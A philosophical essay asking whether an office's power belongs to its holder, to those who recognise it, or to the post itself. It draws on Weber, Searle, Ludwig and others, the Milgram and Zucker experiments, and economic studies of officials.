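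A list of holders with their dates is not enough to define an office. Tichý argued that the president of the United States and the inhabitant of the White House are different offices, even though they have had the same history of occupancy. (The histories differ slightly, since George Washington never lived there.) A president could live somewhere else, so the function that gives an office's holder needs possible situations as well as times. Similarly, if Dana had turned down the job of permit clerk, someone else would have taken it, and it would have been the same job. "The permit clerk" therefore cannot be shorthand for Ruth and Dana in turn.

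Some statements are about the office and others are about the person in it. Tichý's theory explains why this argument fails, although both its premises were true when Číhalová and Rybaříková wrote in 2022. The president of the Czech Republic is the husband of Ivana Zemanová; the president of the Czech Republic is an elective office; therefore the husband of Ivana Zemanová is an elective office. The first premise is about Miloš Zeman, who then held the post, while the second is about the post itself. Logicians call the first kind of statement *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). Similarly, anyone who becomes president must be a Czech citizen, but the presidency itself is not a citizen.

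The sentence "The president will have more power in 2030" can be read both ways. The notation pres(*t*) means the person who is president at time *t*, and P(*x*, *t*) means the power person *x* has at time *t*.

- About the person: P(pres(now), 2030) > P(pres(now), now). The person who is president today will be more powerful in 2030 than today, perhaps as the private owner of a huge company.
- About the office: P(pres(2030), 2030) > P(pres(now), now). Whoever is president in 2030 will be more powerful than the president is today, perhaps because Congress has passed a law that widens the president's emergency powers.

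Someone can believe that the president will be more powerful in 2030 without having any idea who will hold the office. But this could come true without any change in the rules, if voters elected a more persuasive person. To say that the presidency itself had gained power, one would have to compare what the rules allow any president to do in 2030 with what they allow now. Tichý's function only maps each date to a person, so it does not contain this information.

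Tichý's analysis shows that many statements about an office are not about any particular person, which is a problem for the simple version of the holder view. But it does not show that offices themselves have power. It treats an office as a function, and a function cannot veto a bill. In both formulas P measures the power of a person, so a more careful defender of the holder view could accept them as they stand.

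### How much power follows the post?

Weber defined both power and domination as probabilities, so the clerk's case can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose builders comply with 95% of Ruth's stop-work orders while she is the permit clerk, and with 2% of those she gives after she retires. Suppose also that they comply with 2% of Dana's stop-work orders before she takes the post and 95% once she has it.

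On Tuesday morning, compliance with Ruth's orders falls by 93 percentage points and compliance with Dana's rises by 93. Compliance with the permit clerk's orders does not change. In this case, 93 of the 95 points go to whichever of the two women holds the post.

The other 2 points stay with each woman wherever she goes, but they may not be power. Hart raised the problem of a person who would have done the same thing without an order. If 2% of builders were about to stop work anyway, Ruth would get her 2% in retirement without influencing anyone.

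Now suppose that Ruth is unusually forceful, in one of two ways. In the first, builders fear her whether or not she works for the city. In the second, her post is weak, with few penalties behind it, and she makes up for this by explaining the building code very well to people who have to listen to her. Dana is an ordinary clerk in every case.

| Invented case | Ruth in the post | Ruth out of the post | Dana in the post |
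|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clerk | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Feared clerk | 99% | 30% | 95% |
| Persuasive clerk in a weak post | 90% | 2% | 60% |

How much of the feared clerk's 99% compliance is her own depends on how it is calculated. If Ruth loses the post, she keeps 30%, which suggests that a good deal of it is hers. If the city replaces her with Dana, compliance with the clerk's orders drops by only 4 points, which suggests that hardly any of it is. Both calculations are correct. They differ because many builders have two reasons to obey Ruth, and either would be enough. An ordinary person without the post gets 2%. The post alone would add 93 points to this and Ruth's reputation alone would add 28, for an impossible total of 123%, so the two contributions must overlap. Averaging the results of adding the post first and adding the reputation first would credit 81 points to the post and 16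 to Ruth, but that is one convention, and another would divide the credit differently.

Ruth, the persuasive clerk, shows the opposite pattern. When she retires, compliance with her orders falls by 88 points, from 90% to 2%, while compliance with Dana's rises by only 58, from 2% to 60%. The 30-point difference depended on Ruth's skill and position together, so neither she nor Dana has it after she retires.

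Ruth's legal power passes entirely to Dana in all three cases, however much builders fear or admire Ruth. Her practical power may pass almost entirely, as it does for the ordinary clerk, or some of it may be lost. Only measurement can show which happens in a real office.

### What succession leaves to the holder

Succession shows that the power of an office is not a fact about the particular person who holds it. When Dana succeeded Ruth, Dana gained the power to issue permits and Ruth lost it, though neither changed in any other way. The permits Ruth had signed remained valid after she left. Part of a clerk's practical power may be her own, as with the feared clerk, but her legal power is not.

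A more modest version of the holder view survives. It says that a person in the post has the power because she is in the post, and that nothing else has it. A defender of this view would compare the clerk's post to a twenty-pound note. The note buys the same lunch in anyone's hands, and its buying power passes with it from one owner to the next, but the owner is still the one who can buy lunch.

On this version, the holder has the power, but facts about the holder no longer explain it. If the police and the courts stopped treating the permit clerk's orders as binding, builders could ignore both Ruth and Dana, even though neither the women nor the written duties of the post had changed.

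## Is it the power of all the people who recognise the office?

The permit clerk's orders stop builders only while other people treat them as binding. One might conclude that her power consists only of what those people think and do. Weber held a similar view of institutions in general.

### What Weber meant by "the state"

In the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*, Weber wrote that for sociology "there is no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'". This followed from his method, since only individuals attach meaning to what they do. He accepted that lawyers might have to treat a state or a company as a person with rights and duties, but a sociologist who uses the same words means only a pattern in the actual or possible actions of individuals. For the sociologist, a state exists only as long as there is some probability that people will act towards one another in certain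 ways.

On this account, "the building department refused the permit" is short for a set of things that people did or would have done. Dana read the plans and wrote a refusal. Her superior would have upheld it, and the police would have come if the builder had started digging anyway. The actions people would have taken matter a great deal, because in most cases the police never come.

Weber thought that people's ideas of states and offices often had a decisive influence on what they did. Sociologists could invent new, if pedantic, terms to replace words like "state", but they could not remove the ideas from the minds of the people they were studying. In a passage that Heller reproduces in *Weber on the scientific conception of The State, and other concepts*, Weber described the state as countless human actions "bound together by an idea", the belief that certain rules and relations of authority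 are valid. Some people hold this belief consciously, some feel it dimly, and others accept it passively. A neighbour who has never thought about planning law, but who shrugs at the noise because "they've got a permit", helps to sustain that authority.

Weber says little about how a shared belief can give someone a *right* to do something, or how one woman's signature can be the act of a whole city. The American philosophers John Searle and Kirk Ludwig have worked on these problems in detail.

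### Powers that exist because people accept them

People can buy lunch with a twenty-euro note only because they collectively accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape and material. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a "status function", and his examples include the president of the United States and his own post as a professor. People create status functions by following rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C".

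They can also apply such a rule to its own results. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as a marriage. In the building department, some ink counts as Dana's signature, her signature on the right form counts as a permit, and the permit counts as the builder's right to dig. Dana counts as the permit clerk because a letter from the department head counts as an appointment, and he counts as the head for similar reasons.

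According to Searle, people create status functions to create power. Every status function carries what he calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties, permissions and authority. The president, for instance, may veto a bill and must report to Congress every year. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) writes this as "we accept (S has power (S does A))". For the permit clerk, S is Dana and A is issuing permits, so people accept that Dana has the power to issue permits.

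Deontic powers give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. If Dana refuses a permit, the builder has a reason not to dig, even if he wants to start and no inspector is around.

People can accept an office without approving of it. Searle thinks that offices work best when people take them so much for granted that they hardly notice them. He contrasts such offices with dictatorships, where people obey but the threat of subversion never goes away. He gives Stalin as an example of a desperately insecure dictator, although Stalin stayed in power until he died.

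Searle also noticed that some status functions do not attach to anything that already existed. The founders of a company declare that a company exists and then appoint its officers, rather than declaring an existing building or group of people to be a company. A city council does something similar when it creates the post of permit clerk, because the post exists before anyone holds it. Searle calls a corporation an abstract entity with no physical reality, but he also insists that there is only one world, which consists of physical particles. On his view, an office exists only because people represent it as existing.

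Some theorists have tried to explain institutions with less than this. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala imagined two people who follow a simple strategy for a piece of land: use it if you occupied it first, and keep off if the other person did. If both follow it, neither can do better by switching, which game theorists call an equilibrium. They summed this up by saying that the first occupant has a right to exclusive use. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, questioned the word "right". The strategy consists of instructions to use the land or keep off it, but an owner doesn't have to use her land. He added that people drive on the right-hand side of the road because everyone else does, whereas someone who makes a promise is bound by it even if most people break theirs.

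Like Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule, this is a good argument against reducing an office's power to regular behaviour. It does not work against Weber, who included people's beliefs about what is valid in his account. Searle also goes too far in saying that equilibrium theories contribute nothing, since they may help explain why people keep accepting an arrangement once it exists.

### How a clerk can act for a city

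Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, builds on Searle's idea. He calls a status function a "status role" when the person who has it must accept it and use her own judgment to carry it out. Being a judge is a status role, but being a prisoner of war is not, because captors impose that status. Ludwig compares roles to chess pieces. The rules of chess specify what a king can do but not which piece of wood is the king, so the players have to settle that. The city's rules likewise specify what a permit clerk can do, and an appointment settles that the clerk is Dana.

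Ludwig's simplest case of acting for others is a spokesperson. The members of a group agree on a message and choose someone to deliver it, and the audience knows about the arrangement. When she reads out the message in that role, the group has announced it. Ludwig holds that the members are agents of the announcement, with the spokesperson taking only the last step, because her words would not count as the group's without their authorisation.

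Real officials have more freedom. If a club lets its president hire staff, and he hires John Smith and Mary Jones, then the club has hired them, although the members intended only that he hire someone. Officials can also authorise other officials, as when a council appoints a department head who appoints a clerk. In this way a city can grant thousands of permits that no councillor has heard of. People who join later did not authorise any of this, but Ludwig argues that by joining they accept the whole structure, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print.

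Ludwig aims to show that groups can act without being agents themselves. Bratman's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's book of the same name, explains how Ludwig analyses the sentence "The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation is constitutional". On his analysis, it means that all the members of the Court in 1896, and nobody else, were agents of an event, and that this event was a ruling that segregation is constitutional. The sentence does not require a Court over and above the justices. The example is slightly awkward because the analysis makes Justice Harlan and Justice Brewer agents of the ruling, although Harlan dissented and Brewer took no part in the case. Ludwig could reply that both had accepted a procedure under which the majority decides, but this is more convincing for Harlan than for Brewer.

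Bratman's main objection concerns officials who don't care whether the institution works. Ludwig requires the members of an institution to intend that the arrangement as a whole should work. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro had described judges who do their job only for the pay. On Ludwig's theory such a judge does not belong to the state, so when the state convicts someone in her courtroom, she is not among the people acting. Ludwig doubts that such officials exist. Bratman thinks they do, and he is surely right, since Dana's permits would be just as valid if she cared only about her salary. Bratman suggests a looser test, on which some people must support the arrangement and the rest may just respond to the incentives or authority that those people have set up. If so, recognition is spread very unevenly between a committed core and the many people who go along.

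Miller (2021), in another review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, objects that people cannot intend actions they know nothing about. He imagines a relay around the world in which thousands of people each walk a kilometre and hand on a baton. The relay takes years, and many later walkers had not heard of it when the first ones set off, so they had no intentions about the early stages. The same is true of people in a two-hundred-year-old office. The objection makes it unlikely that one shared intention connects Dana with the first permit clerk, though it does not show that anything other than the walkers was walking.

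Miller also asks where the rights and duties of a role come from. Ludwig says that a police officer's rights exist because they are part of an activity in which people deal with one another in certain ways. Miller finds it mysterious that intentions could produce rights. Explaining the rights by an agreement would be circular, because agreements and promises are institutions too. Miller would derive police powers partly from the good they serve, such as law and order. This may be right about what officers morally ought to do, but many offices have had legal powers that did nobody any good. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* makes a related objection, that Searle cannot explain why people have human rights even where nobody recognises them. The objection has little force against his account of offices, because people are not born with official powers such as the right to sign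 building permits.

### An institution as what its officials do

Searle's "we" can include a whole society. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti focus on a smaller group, the officeholders. Bird (2023), in *Passive Corruption*, quotes their definition of an institution as a "system of embodied rule-governed roles", which people occupy and which carry powers for a stated purpose. An institution's actions are the interdependent actions of its members in those roles. In *The Duty-of-Office Accountability and Democratic Power*, el-Wakil writes that institutions on this view are nothing but the interrelated actions of their members.

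Ceva and Ferretti (2023) argue in *La sfida della corruzione politica all’etica pubblica* that assessing a public university requires looking at how its lecturers, administrators and students actually treat each other, because reading its regulations is not enough. Regulations always leave officials some discretion, and Ceva and Ferretti compare an official's mandate to a *canovaccio*, the outline plot from which a troupe of actors improvises. Bocchiola and Ceva (2023), in *Institutional Operability*, contrast this with a French pastry kitchen where everyone follows a recipe. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, public institutions had no such instructions, and officials had to work out what their duties now required.

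This view sounds thoroughly individualist, but Ceva and Ferretti complicate it in *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption*. They say that officials' responsibility for their institution is not collective, since it falls on each of them. But it is not purely individual either, because they have it only as occupants of their roles, within a group that succeeds or fails together. So the building department may consist only of people, but some facts about those people hold only because of the posts they occupy.

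It is also unclear where an official's mandate comes from. El-Wakil points out that political institutions usually define the mandates of other institutions, and that people disagree about what political institutions are for. She asks who has the last word. Ceva and Ferretti reply that no single official does, and that officials work together to keep revising their understanding of the mandate.

Bird describes an official who tries sincerely and thoroughly to stay within her mandate but still makes a decision that does not fit it. He uses the case to argue that corruption depends on motives, but it also shows that an official can be wrong about her own powers. A whole department can be wrong too. Suppose everyone in the building department believes for ten years that the clerk may ban flat roofs, and then a court reads the city's rules and finds that she never could. The department's attitudes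 did not give her the power. Anyone who thinks that attitudes alone determine an official's powers will have to include the attitudes of judges and of everyone who defers to them.

### Positions, buildings and coffee machines

In *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, Gab defends the general approach that Ludwig shares with Ceva and Ferretti. On this approach, a group's actions consist of what its members contribute by carrying out the tasks of their roles. Other theorists think the roles matter more than the people in them.

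The American sociologist James Coleman argued that a modern organisation is made up of positions, which people occupy only temporarily. A family consists of particular people, and if one of them leaves, the relationships change or end. But a company's organisation chart can stay the same after every employee has been replaced.

Although this sounds like a rejection of individualism, Coleman was an individualist about explanation. Coleman (1981) described a framework made up of individual persons with interests and with rights to control certain things. According to *Coleman’s house-of-cards theory of structures* (2015), he deliberately avoided the idea of lasting social structures within which people make their choices. *Coleman on the elementary actor* (2012) quotes his account of the simplest organisation, which begins with a single person who both has the interests at stake and acts. When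 two different people take these parts, as principal and agent, they form a minimal "corporate actor". For Coleman, people create the positions, and the organisation can afterwards run without much regard to who fills them.

The philosopher Katherine Ritchie proposes that groups such as courts and teams are structures of positions and relations, with people filling the positions. On this view, a city council and its pension board can have the same five members and still be different groups, because their positions differ and so do their powers. The view also explains why the building department remained the same department when Dana arrived. But Ritchie's account of what a group is does not explain what gives a position its power, and it is compatible with saying that other people's attitudes do.

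Brian Epstein, in *The Ant Trap* (2015), attacks the assumption that societies are made of people in the way an ant colony is made of ants. Facts about the coffee chain Starbucks, for example, depend on its coffee, machines and buildings as well as its employees and customers. Epstein separates the facts that make something the case from the facts that set up the conditions for it. A sheet of paper is a valid permit because it is the right form with the right signature and date. Those are the right conditions because of what the council voted for and what the courts accept. People's attitudes may help to set the conditions without being among them, and nobody needs to have any attitude to this sheet for it to be valid.

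Michel Foucault's best-known example of power without a particular holder is the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a tower from which a guard can see every prisoner, but the prisoners cannot see whether anyone is in the tower. They therefore behave as if someone always is. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault remarked that almost anyone could operate the panopticon, including the director's servants. It may not matter who the guard is, or even whether he is there, but the prisoners must still know what the tower is for and fear being punished if they misbehave.

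### Dependence, reduction and replacement

These theorists disagree less than they seem to, because they are often defending different claims. One is that no office has power without people. Another is that every fact about an office can be restated as facts about individuals. The third is that explanations that mention only individuals can replace explanations that mention offices. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

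A forgotten office is a good test of whether an office's power depends on people recognising it. Suppose a town passed an ordinance in 1890 creating an inspector of wells, who could close any well he thought unsafe. Nobody has held the post since 1930, and everyone who knew about it has died, but the town never repealed the ordinance. Then a librarian finds the ordinance, the mayor appoints an inspector, and the inspector closes a well. If the owner sues, a court may well uphold the order.

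Something close to this happened in England in 1954, when the city of Manchester complained that a theatre was displaying the city's coat of arms without permission. The case belonged to the High Court of Chivalry, which had not sat for more than two centuries. Lord Goddard, who presided, first had to decide whether the court still existed. He ruled that it did, and the city won.

The inspector's power therefore depends on judges and officials accepting the kind of rule that kept the Witchcraft Act in force in 1944, not on anyone knowing about his post. The answer could change under another rule. In Scotland, for example, some very old statutes can lapse through long disuse, but English statutes cannot. Conversely, every classicist knows what powers the Roman praetor had, but he has none now because nobody accepts the system he belonged to.

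So the dependence claim holds if it is about acceptance of a legal system and not awareness of each office in it. The claim is even clearer for practical power. Between 1930 and the librarian's discovery, nobody gave or obeyed an order as inspector of wells, so on Weber's definition there was no domination, only a legal power that someone could revive.

The reduction claim is weaker, as river boundaries show. In American law, a boundary that follows a river generally moves with it if the channel shifts gradually, but stays where it was if the river suddenly cuts a new course. The Supreme Court applied both rules to the border between Nebraska and Iowa in 1892. Suppose the permit clerk's city lies just west of such a river, which has crept westward for thirty years, so that a spot once on the city's side is now on the other side. The clerk no longer has any power over that spot, even though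 nobody has measured the river and nobody's beliefs, intentions or habits have changed. A complete description of every individual's mind and behaviour would therefore leave out a fact about what the clerk may do.

An individualist can correctly reply that the boundary follows the river only because people accept a rule that puts it there. But the clerk's power still depends on the river's position as well as on people's attitudes, so it is false that this power reduces to the attitudes and actions of the many alone. The reduction may succeed if "facts about individuals" includes the location of every river and document, but then it means little more than that offices are not supernatural.

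A more familiar objection, that any restatement has to mention the office again, is weaker than it looks. If we say that builders obey Dana because they believe she is the *permit clerk*, we still mention the office, but perhaps only as part of what they believe. A historian can likewise report that people once avoided certain women because they believed them to be witches, without implying that witches exist. But although believing a woman is a witch gives her no magic, general acceptance of a clerk does give her the power to issue permits.

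To test the replacement claim, suppose that on Dana's first morning twelve builders receive orders to stop work, and all twelve stop. One is afraid of a fine, another has a brother-in-law in the police, and a third obeys any official document. Twelve such stories explain how the stoppage came about, but they don't show what would have happened if the city had hired someone else, or if twelve other builders had been at work that day. We can infer that from "the permit clerk ordered it", because it identifies what all twelve builders were responding to. The individual stories could supply the same information only if they added that each builder took the order to come from the permit clerk, and then they would mention the office too.

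Sociologists have looked for such effects on a much larger scale. Schneiberg and Clemens, in *The Typical Tools for the Job*, describe institutional theory as a rejection of reductionism, because it explains what people, firms and states do by their surroundings. Early studies found that school enrolment and education policies were more alike across countries than one would expect from their economies. Countries adopted international standards for reporting educational data at 10 to 15 per cent per decade until the Second World War, and then much faster. Later research found that members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, were more likely to have policies that matched its constitution.

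These findings suggest that a country's context can explain what its own characteristics cannot. But they are about countries, and somebody in each education ministry had to read the standards and fill in the forms. Schneiberg and Clemens say that such research is much better at finding associations than at showing what produces them. It gives sociologists a reason to keep explanations that mention institutions, but it does not rule out a fuller account of what individuals did. The replacement claim fails for the simpler reason that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, as the example of the twelve builders illustrates.

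### Do the people who recognise an office have its power?

An office's power depends on people, but it does not follow that the power is theirs. The builder, his neighbours and the local judge all recognise the permit clerk's authority, but they cannot issue a permit, either individually or together. If every resident of the city voted to let the builder dig, he would still need Dana's signature, unless the vote followed a legally recognised procedure.

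If enough residents act together, they can make permits worthless by ignoring them. Searle's insecure dictators are right to worry about this kind of power. But being able to end someone's power is different from having that power. For example, a bank that can ruin an airline by calling in its loans cannot fly the planes. Hardly anyone can make permits worthless alone, because one builder who ignores the clerk usually just gets a fine.

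Ludwig would object that citizens are agents of what their officials do, since citizens authorise those officials. This is plausible for a small club that has voted for its spokesperson, but much less so for a builder who moved to the city for work, dislikes its building code and obeys it to avoid trouble. His compliance helps to maintain the clerk's power, but he has not authorised her to do anything. Ludwig himself recognises a similar limit. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property, the guardian acts in the child's name, but Ludwig does not count the child as buying or selling anything.

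An office therefore depends on people's recognition for its legal power, but recognising the office does not by itself give those people that power. Practical power is different, because some of them also help enforce the clerk's orders. If a bulldozer driver ignores Dana, she needs police officers who are willing to come and a judge who will fine the company. Each of them holds a share of the practical power to stop the work and can withhold it. But most of that share comes from their own offices. A police officer who had retired the day before could do little more about the bulldozer than Ruth could.

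## How much depends on who holds the office?

When a police officer orders a bulldozer driver to stop, the driver may be responding to the uniform, to the confident person wearing it, or to both. Psychologists have tried to separate the two by changing someone's title and seeing whether people treat them differently, and in the laboratory titles matter a good deal. Economists have looked at real offices whose duties stay the same while the people in them change, and have found that the individual matters a good deal too. Both findings can be true, but neither settles who has the power.

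### A light in the dark

The American sociologist Lynne Zucker came closest to isolating the effect of an office, in experiments she published in 1977. She used an old illusion in which a fixed point of light seems to wander in a completely dark room. Sherif (1937) explained that this happens because the viewer can see nothing else by which to locate the light. People cannot check how far it has "moved", so other people's estimates easily sway them.

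Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had already used such exaggerated estimates to start a small tradition in 1961. They planted accomplices in a group to call out large distances, then replaced the members one at a time. The newcomers kept exaggerating for several rounds after the last accomplice left, but their estimates gradually returned to normal.

Zucker asked whether an office would make the tradition last longer. Each participant judged the light alongside an accomplice who gave high estimates. Zucker told some participants only that the accomplice was another participant, and told others that the two of them belonged to an organisation. She told a third group that the accomplice also held the position of "Light Operator" in that organisation. She then tested whether participants passed the high estimates on to newcomers, kept to them later, and resisted attempts to change their minds.

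In all three tests, the estimates took hold best when they came from the Light Operator, less well from a fellow member of the organisation, and least well from an individual. Zucker attributed this to people treating what an officeholder does as impersonal, something that anyone in the post would do and that will continue after the officeholder leaves. In *Institutional Theories of Organization*, Zucker (1987) later described such established practices as easy to pass on to newcomers, able to last without further justification, and hard to change.

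The same review lists rival explanations for findings of this kind. One is that people may follow an officeholder because they think she has better information. The title "Light Operator" suggests knowledge of the light. If participants copied her for that reason, the title worked as evidence of expertise, and it should have had little effect on anyone who understood the illusion.

The Light Operator also gave no orders. Participants lost nothing by agreeing with her, so she had no resistance to overcome, and Weber's definition of power hardly applies. A builder who has hired a crew for the week has a much stronger reason to object. Zucker might answer that the lack of resistance makes the experiment a pure case. She argued that sanctions tend to weaken an institution, because using them implies that people have attractive alternatives. By that standard, a permit clerk who has to fine builders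 every week holds a less firmly established office than a clerk whose orders nobody thinks to question.

Few people followed up the idea. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, complained that researchers nearly always treated a structure as either institutionalised or not, and suggested that the small-group setting of the 1977 work may have been one reason. The 1977 work remains good evidence that a title alone can make an arbitrary judgement last longer when nobody much minds what the judgement is.

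### Who gave Milgram's orders?

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s did involve orders that people minded. Milgram (1963) had the Holocaust in mind, and described obedience as the mechanism that links individual action to political purpose. He told each participant to act as a "teacher" and give a "learner" electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts, for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, an experimenter in a technician's coat told them to carry on.

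In the version of Milgram's experiment that Scientific American describes, the learner shouts at 150 volts that he wants to get out, yet 26 of the 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. Haslam and Perry (2014), in *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, point out that the famous conclusion rests on this single experiment with 40 people, for which they give a rate of 62.5%. Milgram ran many other versions, and FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text from a network that promotes open research, reports obedience rates between 0% and 92.5%, with an average of about 43%.

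In one version of Milgram's experiment, described in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the orders came from someone without the experimenter's title. The experimenter set up the session, then left to answer a telephone call before saying how strong the shocks should be. A second accomplice, whom the participant took for another volunteer, suggested raising the voltage after every mistake and kept insisting on it. Only 4 of 20 participants (20%) continued to the strongest shock.

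The experimenter's position may not explain the whole difference between 65% and 20%, because the real experimenter had also left the room when the ordinary man gave the orders. Milgram tested that change separately. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end, although he still had his title and his connection to Yale. The ordinary man, by contrast, gave his orders in person. The comparison therefore shows that the ordinary man got much less obedience than an experimenter who was present, but not how much of the gap was due to the title.

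Other versions separate the person from the position more clearly. Milgram replaced his stern, technical-looking experimenter with a milder man and the learner with someone who looked tougher. Obedience fell from 65% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance with 40 people in each group. Another version had two experimenters, one of whom took the learner's place when a volunteer supposedly failed to turn up. He demanded to be let out, and his colleague told the participants to continue. Of 20 participants, 13 (65%) went to the end, the same rate as with an ordinary learner. He had the same title as his colleague but was no longer in charge during that session.

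But when an experimenter sat in the chair and an ordinary man gave the orders, all 20 participants stopped as soon as the experimenter protested. So an experimenter could keep his authority while in the chair, but he lost it when another experimenter was there to overrule him. This looks much like obedience to a hierarchy, in which people work out who is entitled to the final say.

Milgram argued that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for their actions. The main objection is that people in this state should obey the clearest orders most readily, but participants tended to refuse them. The experimenter used four scripted prompts, which began with a polite request to continue and ended with a statement that the participant had no other choice. Jerry Burger repeated part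 of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts, and he and his colleagues later found that nobody who heard the fourth prompt continued.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam concluded that Milgram's participants were "engaged followers", who continued because they believed in the scientific project and thought the experimenter spoke for it. This explains the failure of the fourth prompt better than Milgram's account does. It also gives a different reason why the experimenter's position matters, which is that it identifies him as a representative of science. His position should therefore have less influence on people who care nothing for science. The results are also harder to interpret because many participants had doubts about the shocks. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain.

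In a 1966 hospital study, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested how nurses would respond to a doctor they knew only by a title and a voice. An unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient a drug at twice the maximum dose on the label. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, so even a real doctor would have had no authority to give this one. Still, 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug, and an observer had to stop them. But the drug was fictitious, so none of them could have known much about it. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Nurses deferred to the title much less when they could judge the order for themselves, as the information explanation of Zucker's results would also predict.

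### Orders from a machine

Replacing the experimenter with a machine removes the human holder of the office. In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename computer files by hand, a task so dull that everybody soon wanted to stop. Either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Of those with the human, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot. The study had only 27 participants, and a hidden person controlled the robot, which they believed was acting by itself.

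Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński found no such gap in Poland in 2023. They used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, with ten shock buttons, and 90% of participants pressed all ten whether a robot or a human gave the instructions. But an experiment with 40 people can hardly detect a difference when nearly everybody obeys.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in all. People complied less with unethical instructions when the supervisor was an AI. Both supervisors had the same position and gave the same instruction, so the drop in compliance came from what people thought about the occupant. The effect of a job title evidently depends on who or what holds it.

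A 2025 study by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Magda Franjo, which also had people rename files, found a smaller gap than the Canadian study did. In it, 63% obeyed a humanoid robot to the end, against 75% for a human supervisor. People also worked more slowly under the robot, so these percentages don't capture the full difference in compliance.

It is unclear whether the participants were obeying the robot or the psychologists who had placed it in the room and given it a part to play. They had come to a university, and someone who presses a shock button because a robot tells him to may see the robot as the psychologists' equipment and be obeying them. To test whether people accept a machine as an official, a researcher would have to vary who had put it in charge and what it was entitled to decide. These experiments mainly varied the supervisor.

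### The same post with different people in it

Governments seldom choose officials at random, which makes it hard to measure an official's effect by comparing an office before and after a change. If a ministry sends its best managers to its worst offices, those offices may still look bad after the managers arrive, and the managers will look worse than they are. Researchers therefore look for changes caused by transfers, queues and deaths that have little to do with how well an office is doing.

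Russian schools, hospitals and other public bodies buy supplies through procurement officers, many of whom buy for more than one body. Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi (2023) used this overlap in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, which covers 16 million purchases. If an officer gets cheap paper for both a school and a clinic, the saving probably comes from her. If the clinic pays too much no matter which officer buys for it, the clinic is the likelier cause. The researchers compared prices for the same narrowly defined goods across many such combinations, and attributed 39% of the variation in prices to the officers and organisations that managed the purchases. The buyers who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so their low prices did not come from buying worse goods.

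The 39% covers officers and organisations together, and it is a share of the differences between prices, so it doesn't mean that a bad officer pays 39% more. The study's other main result is more striking for a theory of offices. Russia had one rule for everybody that gave domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding. It improved purchasing substantially, but only where the less effective officials applied it, so nobody could have predicted its effect from the rule alone.

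In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2022), Alessandra Fenizia studied managers whom Italy's social security agency rotated between its local offices. The offices process pension and benefit claims, so she could measure the work done per employee, adjusted for the difficulty of each kind of claim. If productivity rises when a manager arrives at one office and rises again when the same manager moves to another, the manager is probably the reason. Fenizia found that a manager one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six managers, raised an office's productivity by 10%.

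These managers had little control over hiring, dismissal or pay. Much of the gain came from older employees who chose to retire when a more productive manager took over. The rules gave the manager no power to remove them, so her practical influence went beyond her legal power, and it moved with her from one town to the next. Fenizia calculated that the agency could raise its output by at least 6.9% by sending its better managers to its largest and most productive offices, without changing the posts, staff or rules.

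A closer parallel to the permit clerk is the American disability examiner, who reads a file and decides whether the applicant is too disabled to work. Offices assign cases largely by who is free, so strict and lenient examiners receive similar applicants, and differences in their approval rates must come mainly from the examiners themselves. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) used these differences in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* to estimate that, for 23% of applicants, getting benefits depended on which examiner handled the file.

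Among these marginal applicants, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits. The effect ranged from zero for people with severe impairments to about 50 points for those with milder ones. The examiners held the same job and applied the same regulations, but some were more lenient than others, and that difference changed these applicants' working lives.

No queue assigns cases among holders of the most powerful offices, but researchers can study what happens when a holder dies. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Voters often remove a leader because the economy is failing, but the timing of these deaths did not depend on the economy. Jones and Olken compared economic growth in the years before and after each death and found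 that it changed more than chance would explain. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

The effect came from autocracies, with no clear sign of it in democracies. This fits the idea that courts, parliaments and elections limit how much difference a leader can make. But 57 deaths is a small sample when divided by type of government, and growth in poor autocracies is volatile for many reasons. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth, and found few that could be clearly distinguished from random variation. The evidence that leaders matter in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular leader did.

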